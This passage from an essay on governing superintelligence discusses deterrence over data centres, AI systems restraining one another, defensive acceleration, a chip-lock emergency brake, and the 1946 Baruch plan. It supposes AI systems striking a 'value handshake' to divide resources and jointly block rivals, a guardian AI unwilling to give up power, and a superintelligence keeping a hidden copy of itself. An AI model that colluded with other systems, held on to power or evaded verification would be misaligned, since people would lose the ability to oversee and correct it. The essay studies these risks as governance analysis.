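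Misunderstandings could start a war too. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is ahead. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack. They also suggest building data centres far from cities. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences, so that both stayed vulnerable to retaliation. States could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres.

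Deterrence cannot do much about people who have little to lose or whom nobody has noticed. A threat against a government's data centres would not frighten the forty engineers in the warehouse, who think their work is safe and do not know anyone is looking for them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want states to track chips and keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. As the computing power needed to build a rival falls, controlling chips becomes harder, and deterrence between governments covers less of the danger.

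Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because states would cheat unless someone could check on them and threaten force. Scher and colleagues later proposed an agreement with inspectors and the option to disrupt forbidden projects, so the two plans are similar in this respect. They differ more in how they end. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the deterrence standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push states to open their projects to inspection. Deterrence might then lead to a treaty, provided no crisis came first.

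### Many AI systems watching one another

AI systems could also restrain one another, an approach Turchin and colleagues included among their global solutions to the AI safety problem. If no system could overpower the rest, and one started building a weapon or helping a rival, the others could act together against it. People would then not have to rely entirely on the aims of a single system.

Protection by many AI systems works best if the systems would fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five of equal strength, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that most of the systems are misaligned is below 1 per cent. If all five came from similar training and shared the same flaws, it could be as high as 10 per cent. Defenders must also have the advantage. Even if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the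 five is misaligned is 41 per cent, so if one system can cause a catastrophe before the others respond, five systems are more dangerous than one.

A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argued that several superintelligences would end up as a singleton anyway. If one was strong enough, it would take over and prevent others from being created. Otherwise, they would agree to pursue a compromise between their aims, which the commenter called a "value handshake".

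Two AI systems might prefer dividing resources to fighting over them. Suppose system A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against system B, and the war would destroy 30 per cent of the resources they both want. On average, A would get 42 per cent of the original resources and B 28 per cent. Both would do better by splitting the resources 60 to 40 without a war. They would then share an interest in stopping any newcomer that might demand a new division.

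The handshake is plausible, but each system would have to know the other's strength and be sure the other would keep the agreement. States have always found both difficult. Advanced AI might make them easier, and Rendall and colleagues mention that it could also help countries make binding commitments.

Together, the AI systems could become a guardian even if they kept separate aims. Like a single guardian, a group able to stop any rival could very probably stop any government too. If the systems had a reliable way to make joint decisions, they would form what Bostrom calls a singleton. Without a way to do this, a rival might survive by turning them against one another.

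An aligned superintelligence could step back more easily if it were one of a group of AI systems. It could shut down without leaving people exposed if the others could stop rivals without it and it trusted their aims. But the systems could not all leave for this reason. At some point, one more departure would leave too few to stop a rival, and the remaining systems would together face the same dilemma as a single guardian.

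If each AI system obeys a different government, an agreement among the systems is an agreement among those governments, and people in other countries have no part in it. The commenter accepted that the outcome would depend on who was involved when the first systems started, and saw this as an ordinary political struggle with very high stakes. The essay's author replied that power-hungry people would win that struggle, and that the only way to prevent this was not to build a superintelligence.

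### Making attacks fail

The last approach is to accept that rivals will appear and to limit the damage they can do. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders, particularly those that do not require a central authority. Examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that is harder to hack and tools that help people recognise false information.

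Buterin's approach is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on avoiding a powerful authority that decides which technologies to slow down. Hospitals, companies and households would protect themselves. They would need to detect infections and break-ins, but nobody would have to know what was happening in every warehouse. If these defenses were enough, a guardian could shut down completely without a replacement.

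Buterin was not sure that defences would be ready in time. In 2025 he also suggested an emergency brake that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would have a lock that let them keep working only if three international bodies gave their approval every week. The bodies could not approve some chips without approving all the others, so none of them could favour one country's machines, but together they could shut down every chip with the lock. Chips without it would be unaffected.

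In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society as a whole should become more resilient. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be slowed because people and organisations change more slowly than the technology. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore argue that society should have many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

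Part of their argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that organisations adopt AI very slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and their caution gives society time to adapt.

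But an attacker does not need a hospital's permission to use AI against it. Slow adoption can even help the attacker, because the hospital may also be slow to install the defences that AI makes possible. Governments can be slow too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends resilience as an alternative to measures such as restricting what AI companies may release, but also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

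Another reason for preferring resilience, summarised in the critical blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that drastic measures against superintelligence will do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. That is a fair warning about a halt or a guardian. The post replies that the more important question is whether AI might transform human life more than any earlier technology, and says that it might. Resilience is a sensible investment in either case, but there is disagreement about whether it would be enough.

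Scher and colleagues think it would not. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely difficult to defend against. In other areas, defence may win eventually but arrive too late. For example, people may one day be able to secure all critical software, but AI could attack it before they finish. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for, such as new methods of psychological manipulation.

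Defence would be enough only if people had the resources to protect against every serious kind of attack, and had that protection in place before a rival could use the attack. Very good protection might still fail. If a rival had twenty independent ways to attack and people could block each with 99 per cent reliability, they would block all twenty only about 82 per cent of the time. With 99.9 per cent reliability, they would block all twenty about 98 per cent of the time. People would also have to keep a rival from growing stronger after a failed attack, or it could try again.

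These conditions are much easier to meet if the rival is only slightly ahead of the AI systems that defenders use. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research by itself, partly to get early warning of faster progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The researchers will repeat the tests with better models, so the first results are weak evidence of how long defenders have. Resilience was supposed to make a balance among AI systems unnecessary, but it will depend on one if defenders need superintelligent systems of their own to keep up.

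Partial success would still help, because a world with secure software and rapid vaccine production could survive attacks from many weaker rivals. A guardian would then have fewer reasons to intervene and could leave earlier.

### Who gives up power first?

A guardian, or the state that owned one, might offer to step back once a treaty or strong defences were working. Others might want it to give up its power before they accepted inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

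That June, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and could inspect every country. No state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

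The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The two countries never reached agreement, and the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly in August 1949.

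The argument from rivals supports Baruch's order, because a guardian that left before the new protection worked would expose people to the danger it was there to prevent. But everyone else would have to trust the guardian in the meantime, and its owners could always say that the new protection was not quite ready. The two sides might move in small steps, with a matching cut in the guardian's powers for each new group of inspectors. That would be difficult if the power to stop rivals could not be divided.

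The comparison fails in several ways. The American monopoly lasted only four years because the United States did not stop the Soviet project. A guardian could stop any rival's project, so rivals could not end its monopoly by catching up, and its owners would feel less pressure to compromise. Bombs also cannot copy themselves or have aims of their own. Inspectors might have verified that the United States had dismantled its bombs, but they could hardly verify that a superintelligence had kept no hidden copy. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which an authority can guard at the source, while better algorithms spread as knowledge and make each later project cheaper.

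The most hopeful difference is that countries could agree to a halt before anyone has a superintelligence. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues count as a real loss, but it would not be giving up a weapon that already gave it control over everyone else. The United States and China could stop their largest training runs on the same day and let inspectors in together.
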